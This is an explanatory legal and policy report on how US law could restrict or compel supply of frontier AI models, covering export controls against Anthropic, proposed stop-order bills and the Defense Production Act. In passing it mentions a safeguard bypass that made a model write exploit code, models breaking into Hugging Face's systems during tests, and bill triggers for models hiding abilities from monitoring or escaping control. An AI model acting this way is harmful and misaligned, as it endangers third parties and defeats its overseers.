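The last row looks most like the one above it. BIS still had those three opinions on its website in June, and companies that sell cloud software have long relied on them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein observes that the House evidently thought existing law did not cover such use.

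The government's best reply is that access to a model gradually releases the technology, because developers can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this with its models. The argument depends on whether enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues by analogy that the possibility of distillation shouldn't count as a release. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy works well for foreigners inside the United States but is weaker for those abroad, because sending controlled object code out of the country is an ordinary export.

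Distillation also requires a very large number of answers. Collecting 10 million through 1,000 accounts, each asking 500 questions a day, would take 20 days. A rule against bulk use, with a duty to look for linked accounts, would target this directly. The June letter also stopped requests that contribute almost nothing to a copy of the model, such as a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet.

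Rozenshtein suggests treating a model's answers as controlled technology. This avoids the argument about release, because an answer plainly reaches the user. An answer could be controlled if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The control list already has a suitable entry, which since 2022 has covered technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exemption for people reporting vulnerabilities or responding to an attack. Working attack code written for a stranger might need a licence, while a bug report sent to the software's maker would not.

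This seems the most promising theory for the government, but it would support a much narrower order than the one Lutnick signed. His letter named two models but didn't specify a kind of answer or a controlled item that the answers would help to build. Rozenshtein himself thinks that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has requested yet are only potential access.

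Anthropic's possible defences have weaknesses too. The regulations exempt software that is widely available to the public, which is a plausible defence according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But Anthropic would have to argue both that having hundreds of millions of users makes Fable 5 public and that using it reveals nothing of the underlying technology. A judge might accept one of these arguments but is unlikely to accept both.

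Sanctions law covers services more clearly than export law does, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably belong in that category, so the government could not easily use sanctions in place of export controls.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, not Anthropic, challenged the letter in court. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute and that a model's answers were informational materials.

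The Export Control Reform Act limited Legion's legal options, as it would for a company in any industry. It exempts most of BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. But in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

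*Legion Legaltech v. United States* ended before a judge could rule on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane is the law firm that represented Legion and a leading critic of how the government handled the affair. Lutnick had reserved the right to bring back the controls, which would have given Legion an argument for continuing, but a small company whose software worked again had little reason to pay for more litigation. BIS therefore still has no ruling for or against its theory.

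### What a model adds, or what it can do

The legal dispute reflects a disagreement about when a model should be controlled at all. Hoefer distinguishes two tests. The first is based on what the model adds to the abilities an adversary can already get elsewhere. The second is based only on whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if many other models have it too.

| Case | Control under the added-ability test? | Control under the ability-alone test? |
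|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, judged by what Amazon's bypass produced | No, since older models could do the same | Yes, since it wrote exploit code |
| Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Yes, since it was better at hacking than any other model | Yes |
| A model as good as Mythos 5, after public models have caught up | No | Yes |

Anthropic based its defence on the first test. The results covered only what Amazon's bypass had produced, so they didn't show that a better bypass would be equally harmless.

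The history of encryption controls also supports the added-ability test, since the controls hurt American sellers while foreign customers bought elsewhere. Section 4817 supports it too, because it requires officials to consider development abroad. The Diffusion Rule applied the same idea by exempting models weaker than the best open model.

The case for looking at ability alone is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This test is also much easier to apply, because judging what a model adds requires knowing what every other important model in the world can do. Hoefer expects agencies without that knowledge to drift towards the ability test.

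The better choice depends partly on what the foreigner receives. A developer that sends its weights abroad can't get them back, so caution makes sense even when the gain to an adversary is uncertain. If the developer offers only access, it can cut that off within hours, as Anthropic showed, so officials have room to ask for evidence that the model would help an adversary. Cutting off access would still not reverse an attack that had already happened or remove a copy that someone had already distilled from the model.

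Either test would be better if BIS published it, because no public standard links CAISI's test results to a restriction. After the June order, Anthropic proposed part of such a standard, a scale for rating ways to bypass a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so officials would need to set their own thresholds for action.

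### Speed, and the limits of a letter

Few other legal tools could have removed a model from the market in one evening. BIS needed no new statute, public comment or approval from other departments, and it could lift the order just as easily. That speed would be valuable if somebody discovered a truly dangerous bypass. The threat of another order also remains after the first is lifted. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review that President Trump had set up ten days before the letter.

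The letter gave Anthropic no test to meet and no hearing, and the later letter lifting the controls promised neither in future cases. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the president's order had disclaimed, with even less process. Officials also invited suspicion about their motives by dealing with one company in private. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers.

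BIS could keep much of the speed and remove some of these faults. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry on the control list under 0Y521, a code that BIS reserves for items it has not yet classified. The entry would specify the technical abilities of concern and apply to every developer. BIS could still send a letter in an emergency, but the letter could expire after, say, 14 days unless BIS published its reasons.

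No redesign would make export control suitable for dangers at home. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked passports could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving American customers, including criminals. Export control would constrain Cedar, the invented company that sells nothing, even less. If all its staff were citizens or permanent residents and its weights stayed in the country, it could train a dangerous model and use it internally without exporting anything.

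## Stop orders written into statute

After the June order against Anthropic, LawAI's Bullock (2026) called for legislation in *Congress Should Do Something* because officials had relied on powers never designed for AI. A new statute could apply even to Cedar, the hypothetical company that export controls would hardly affect.

The European Commission can already demand a model's withdrawal under the AI Act. In the United States, two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would create the power to issue stop orders. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Neither bill has become law,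 and the details of section 8 below come from the July text.

### What the Secretary must find

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power applies to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, so it covers Cedar. The Secretary could also issue a partial order, such as one that ends public access to a model but lets vetted partners keep using it, or one that forbids a developer to connect a test model to the internet.

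A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help with a weapon, where that help is not publicly available; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. If a model helped with 100 separate thefts of $50 million each, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single theft would be large enough to count.

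The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending", and applies it to the risk, not the harm. Read literally, the bill covers a risk that exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A court might well require something closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

The bill excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only if they can find it from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main defence in June, that rival models had found the same software flaws, would so not fit this exclusion. The company could still argue that help from any public chatbot is "publicly available", since the bill uses those words in its clause on weapons.

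The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason not to publish any methods, so Congress should require publication. The Secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the new office's many other duties, which include licensing verifiers and reviewing every incident report.

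### Forty-five days without a judge

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the risk is too close to wait.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
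| 10 | Last day for Alder to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if Alder applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary issues a final order, which Alder can challenge in court |
| 55 | If Alder sues on day 45, last day for the court to set a schedule |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

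The Secretary chooses the officer who conducts the hearing. At that stage the government has to show Alder the information it relied on and bears the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In court the burden in effect moves to Alder, because the judge can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Suing does not suspend the order.

Until there is a final order, the courts can hear only constitutional challenges to section 8 itself or to the Secretary's authority. If a provisional order lapses and no final order follows, the bill seems to leave no other way to challenge the order. A Secretary could use section 8 to shut down a model for 18 days, as long as Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline in June, then let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. Alder could argue that this denies it due process.

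The bill bars the Secretary from issuing one provisional order after another on the same facts. An order is also hard to evade, because it applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, and it binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps the developer disobey. But it does not bind someone unconnected to the developer who has already downloaded the weights and acts alone.

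### Going to court within 72 hours

A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would put the burden of going to court on the government rather than the developer. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. After a request, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but it would lapse if the court did not rule by a set deadline, which ARI does not specify.

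To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. American courts generally take this to mean evidence that a reasonable person might accept as sufficient, which can be less than a 51 percent probability, so the gap between this standard and the "adequate evidence" in section 8 is smaller than the wording suggests. The more important difference is that an independent judge would assess the evidence within days or weeks.

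| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Senior officials named in the law |
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Internal use | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No fixed end | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
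| First review | A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary | The same Secretary, within five days | A judge |

ARI's plan gives the government three days to file its request, but doesn't require it to prove its case by then. Three days would be very little time to prepare a case about a complicated model, perhaps with classified evidence. Judges already handle urgent requests on short deadlines. Under the federal rules, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side generally lasts no more than 14 days, and Congress could use the same period as the deadline for a ruling. ARI's procedure is the better one because a government with good evidence would lose little by following it.

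### How regulators stop reactors, drugs and devices

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down immediately if public health or safety requires it (10 CFR 2.202). The operator can ask a hearing board to lift the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. The NRC has described adequate evidence as trustworthy facts that would persuade a reasonably cautious person, which is close to the standard police must meet to make an arrest.

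On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. No accident had happened, and neither reactor restarted for about two years. The Commerce Department would find it hard to issue a similar order under section 8, because careless staff alone are not evidence of an impending catastrophe. The NRC has more freedom because a reactor operator needs a licence and must keep meeting its conditions.

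The FDA cannot order the recall of most drugs. It can ask the company to recall them, warn the public, or go to court to have them seized. K.C. Pharmaceuticals' recall in February 2026, for example, was formally voluntary. Companies usually agree to recalls because they fear lawsuits and the FDA's other powers.

Congress has given the FDA the power to order recalls of some products, including medical devices, vaccines and other biological products, food and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids. If a medical device will probably cause death or serious harm, the FDA first orders the company to stop distributing it and tells doctors to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days, and the FDA can order a recall only afterwards. Under section 8, an AI developer could wait 40 days for the result of its hearing.

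The health secretary can also suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard" to the public. Joseph Califano did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. This appears to be the only use of the power, and patients still had about three months to change drugs. A federal court in Washington refused to block the suspension and did not require proof of an immediate crisis. The same court would hear challenges to section 8 orders, so the government could use the phenformin case to defend a broad reading of "imminent".

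### What it would cost to disobey

Disobeying a section 8 order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. The total could be higher if a court treated, say, public release and internal use as two violations.

The fine would equal four and a half years of revenue for Birch, the invented company that earns $100 million a year. Alder, with $3 billion a year, earns about $370 million in 45 days, so the fine would exceed its revenue during the order. But OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, and for a company earning at that rate, the fine would be 18 percent of the roughly $2.5 billion it takes in over 45 days.

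A developer that takes in more than $10 million a day from one model, or $3.65 billion a year, would lose less revenue by paying a fine of $10 million a day than by obeying a stop order. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day only doubles that threshold. A penalty set as a share of revenue, as in the EU, would be a better deterrent for the largest companies.

The FRONTIER Act's other sanctions are harder to treat as a business expense. The Attorney General can get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, which courts normally require. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison.

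### A threshold too high to act in time

Officials may have the power to stop something dangerous and still hesitate to use it. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers later found the deep corrosion. They drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant.

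A Commerce Secretary who had to predict 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage might hesitate even longer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without any reported loss on that scale, so to justify a stop order the Secretary would have had to predict much worse harm. Officials might also hear about a danger late. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, but only about five developers would have to hire a verifier. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral.

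The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists its triggers, which include 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, loss of control, and a model hiding its abilities from monitoring. Officials could begin by slowing the model down, but only after an incident, and the bill excludes incidents during structured tests. The July intrusions happened during the companies' own tests, so even they might not have counted. Cedar would be exempt because the bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such models.

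Congress could combine the two approaches by matching the evidence required to the severity of the order. A reported loss of control could justify a three-day ban on connecting the model to the internet, without officials having to forecast a disaster. Suspending a model that millions of people use would still require the full finding. Another solution, suggested by ARI, is to make developers state in their safety frameworks when they will stop. Officials would then only have to show that a developer had passed its own limit. Developers would be tempted to set vague limits, so this solution depends on the federal minimum standards that ARI also proposes.

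### A power that could single out one firm

A lower threshold would also make it easier for officials to punish a company they dislike. Section 8 would give the power to the same office that acted against Anthropic in June. Only final orders have to be public, so a company could lose its main product for six weeks without the public seeing the government's reasons.

Time limits offer less protection than they appear to if officials can keep renewing an order. The Energy Department kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closure in May 2025 with a series of 90-day emergency orders. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) finds that the administration's orders overriding plant retirements differ significantly from past practice and have a weak legal basis. Final orders under Section 8 also last 90 days and can be renewed any number of times. Congress could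 require a judge to approve any renewal after the first.

The bill's main protection against misuse is its exclusivity clause. No federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through section 8. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8, so the AI Kill Switch Act would need to add that reference if Congress passed both bills. A developer could sue over any order that bypassed section 8, and the order would be unenforceable.

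But the clause depends on the government's reason for acting. The June letter to Anthropic cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and the Commerce Department could argue that this was a different ground. It could also avoid the clause by describing a danger as serious but not imminent. Officials with weaker evidence of danger would then have more freedom to use other laws than officials with strong evidence.

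Congress could close this gap by extending the clause to any order that restricts a model because of its dangerous abilities, with an exception for ordinary export controls on weights. To guard against favouritism, it could also require the Secretary to name comparable models from other developers and explain why the order does not cover them. A court could then examine that explanation if the government shut down one company's model and left its rivals' equally capable models on the market.

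## Compelling a company to supply its model

A stop order does not let the government use a model. If officials want one for the army and the developer refuses their terms, their main legal option is Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Pentagon threatened to use Title I against Anthropic in February 2026, and when the company still refused, blacklisted it under other laws. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on the blacklisting, but neither decided whether the government could have compelled Anthropic to supply its model.

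### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) contains three powers. Under the priority power, a government official puts a rating on a purchase order, and the supplier must fill that order before any unrated one. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a developer that rents its chips would pass it to the owner of the data centre. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year. Most are routine, and some are for software (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

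The acceptance power lets the government require a company to take a contract it would rather decline. Suppliers accept rated orders every day, but the government has seldom forced a company to make something new. In March 2020 President Trump used the power to order General Motors to build ventilators, which it had never sold. The company was already preparing to build them with a small manufacturer, so it had little reason to challenge the order in court.

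The allocation power lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. Officials used it in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein relies on, found that officials had barely used it since. He compared its broad wording to the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

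Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

### What a supplier may refuse

The Commerce Department's rules on rated orders (15 CFR 700.13) require a supplier to accept them on the same prices and terms as comparable unrated orders. It must turn down an order that it cannot fill by the delivery date. It may also refuse in a few other cases, including these:

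- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale.
- The supplier doesn't sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

The own-use exception would apply to Cedar, the hypothetical company that trains models and sells nothing. But the Commerce Department can direct a supplier to accept an order despite these exceptions. To resist such a direction, the company has to argue that the order goes beyond the statute.

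### A renewal measured in weeks

Most of the DPA, including Title I, expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few provisions are permanent, including one that shields companies from damages for obeying an order.

President Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September that funds most of the government until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to the same date, among several other extensions. Congress therefore appears to have renewed the act until then without rewriting Title I. The administration was still using the DPA in October, to increase fuel production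 (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026)).

A House bill would extend the act for five years and restrict the use of Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Representative Warren Davidson tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill through an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026). If Congress passes neither the House bill nor another short extension, the president loses the power to issue new Title I orders.

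### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the military looser terms than the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

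That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

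Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Despite these bans, both men expected the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six more months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

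On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had argued for the decision, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington. The Pentagon never issued a DPA order.

### Two defensible positions

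The Pentagon mainly argued that voters and courts control the military and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Michael also feared losing the software in the middle of an operation. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

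Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets by itself. It also thought that AI allowed surveillance on a scale lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey existing law was not enough. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon is right that a commander cannot wait for a vendor to respond, and this is a good reason to buy a different model. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so. But it is weaker grounds for calling the company dangerous, because the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for more than a year and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

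OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced on the day of the ban, complicates the government's account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement preserved the same two principles. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, explain that OpenAI relied on technical safeguards and on its own staff working beside officials, whereas Anthropic had wanted contractual prohibitions. They ask whether the Pentagon objected to the limits or to a vendor having independent control over them. Hegseth's complaint about a company seizing "veto power" suggests that the vendor's control mattered more to the Pentagon than the limits did.

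### Four things the Pentagon could have ordered

Hegseth's threat did not specify exactly what he would order, and the legal answer changes with the demand.

| Demand | Government's best argument | Company's best reply | Who has the better case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster access to the existing model | The priority power | It cannot deliver in time | Government |
| The same model without contractual limits | The president can allocate services on his own conditions | The limits are regular terms of sale, and there is no shortage | Unclear |
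| A retrained model | "Services" include developing critical technology | It does not supply that product | Company |
| A copy of the weights to keep and modify | Weights are a product or technical information | It does not sell copies on those terms | Company |

A government demand for faster access is the easy case. If the Pentagon needed 5 percent of the capacity of Alder, the invented company with a popular chatbot, Alder would have to provide it even if that slowed service for ordinary customers.

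Hegseth most likely wanted the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that removing the limits doesn't change the product, because the weights and abilities stay the same. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slight advantage, because the allocation power lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

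The Commerce Department's rules reduce that advantage. They allow allocation only when supply is too short for priority orders to meet defence needs, or when those orders would badly disrupt the civilian economy. The Pentagon disliked the terms on which Claude was supplied, but it had no shortage of the model. Officials could change the rule, but a judge would then see them rewriting a power meant for shortages to win a contract dispute.

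### Retraining a model under orders

An order to retrain Claude would require much more. The trained model tends to refuse some requests even if the contract allows them, and Anthropic's engineers would have to change its weights to remove that tendency.

Baker reports that federal emergency and homeland security officials think the DPA lets them order products a company does not ordinarily make. He doubts this, because Congress ought to have stated such a power clearly. The Commerce Department's exception for items "not supplied" and the major questions doctrine also weigh against the officials' reading. The 2020 ventilator order supports it slightly, but General Motors never contested that order.

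The government could reply that the act defines services to include the development of critical technology, and that Anthropic had already made Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that refuses less often. Adjusting the model further for the same customer looks less like making a new product than building ventilators did for a carmaker. This is probably the government's best argument for requiring a modest change to what the model refuses.

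The power to compel supply does not extend to a model fit to run weapons without supervision. Developers already give government testers versions with reduced safeguards, so Lee and colleagues overstate the general case when they argue that removing trained safeguards produces a fundamentally different and less predictable system. But a model that no longer refuses to select a target may still select the wrong one. Making the model reliable is a research problem, and an order cannot guarantee a solution. A judge would also struggle to tell whether unwilling engineers had done their best.

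### The iPhone cases

The closest earlier disputes concerned locked iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple estimated the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. The FBI found another way into the phone in March and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order.

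Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock a drug suspect's phone, even though Apple could bypass the phone's older software without writing anything new. He thought the government was asking him for authority that "Congress chose not to confer".

These cases help an AI developer less than they appear to, because the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, while Congress wrote the DPA to direct private companies. The Pentagon would therefore start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Rozenshtein still expects judges to hesitate before making a company build something at odds with its own product.

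### Whether retraining compels speech

A developer could also object under the First Amendment. It could argue that its training choices are editorial, so an order to reverse them would make it express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites whose message she opposed.

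The government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law denying federal funding to universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out. The Court reasoned that a school does not speak by letting recruiters in.

Supplying an unchanged model without contractual limits resembles admitting the recruiters, because the company creates nothing new. Retraining is closer to designing the website, but a soldier who reads an answer from a model altered on government orders is unlikely to take it for the developer's opinion. The limits of the statute are therefore a stronger argument against retraining than the speech claim, which is still useful as a second argument.

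### A copy of the weights

The DPA's definition of materials includes products and related technical information, so the government could try to order a copy of the weights. But if a company only offers access to its model through its own servers, the exception for items it does not supply would apply fairly directly.

Anthropic's position was less clear. It provided Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor to run on government systems, and could not then access, change or shut down that copy. The Pentagon may therefore have needed only permission to copy and retrain a model it was already running. But a licence to run a model is a different product from a right to modify it and pass it on, just as buying a program does not include the right to rewrite and distribute it. Taking ownership of the model would be a seizure, which raises separate questions of authority and compensation.

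### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two supply-chain laws. Under one of them, only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
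| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "otherwise manipulate" |
| Measures reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless in the end |

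In California, Judge Rita Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless". The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. He warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Judge Lin held that the measures were retaliation for protected speech. She added that the statute gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

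The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 act much more broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean only to arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean to decline to allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without any hostile motive, and the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". Anthropic argued that it could not alter a deployed model. The judges replied that the Pentagon would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape how each one behaved.

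Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive acts, because the verbs next to "manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's best point is that the 2018 act covers "any person", while the older law covers an adversary. But its reading of "manipulate" is too broad. It would also cover a mapping company whose licence forbids the army to resell its maps, since that company controls its product and declines to allow something.

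The different definitions explain how both courts could be right about their own statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin on hers. But they don't explain why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. That disagreement comes partly from the measures each court reviewed, because a ban on unrelated business looks more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own systems does. Still, the two rulings are hard to reconcile on motive, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute.

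Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

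### Compelling supply and punishing refusal

A DPA order would have let the Pentagon use Claude, but officials would have had to state what they wanted, pay for it and defend their reading of the statute. Bullock expected Anthropic to obey such an order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a judge to suspend it. A judge can sometimes do that within days.

The blacklist deprived the Pentagon of a product that Hegseth had just praised, but it was easier to defend because judges defer more to officials on national security and on what the government buys. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the blacklist, weighing military needs against the "financial harm to a single private company". The blacklist was therefore in force for more than six months before the court ruled on whether it was lawful.

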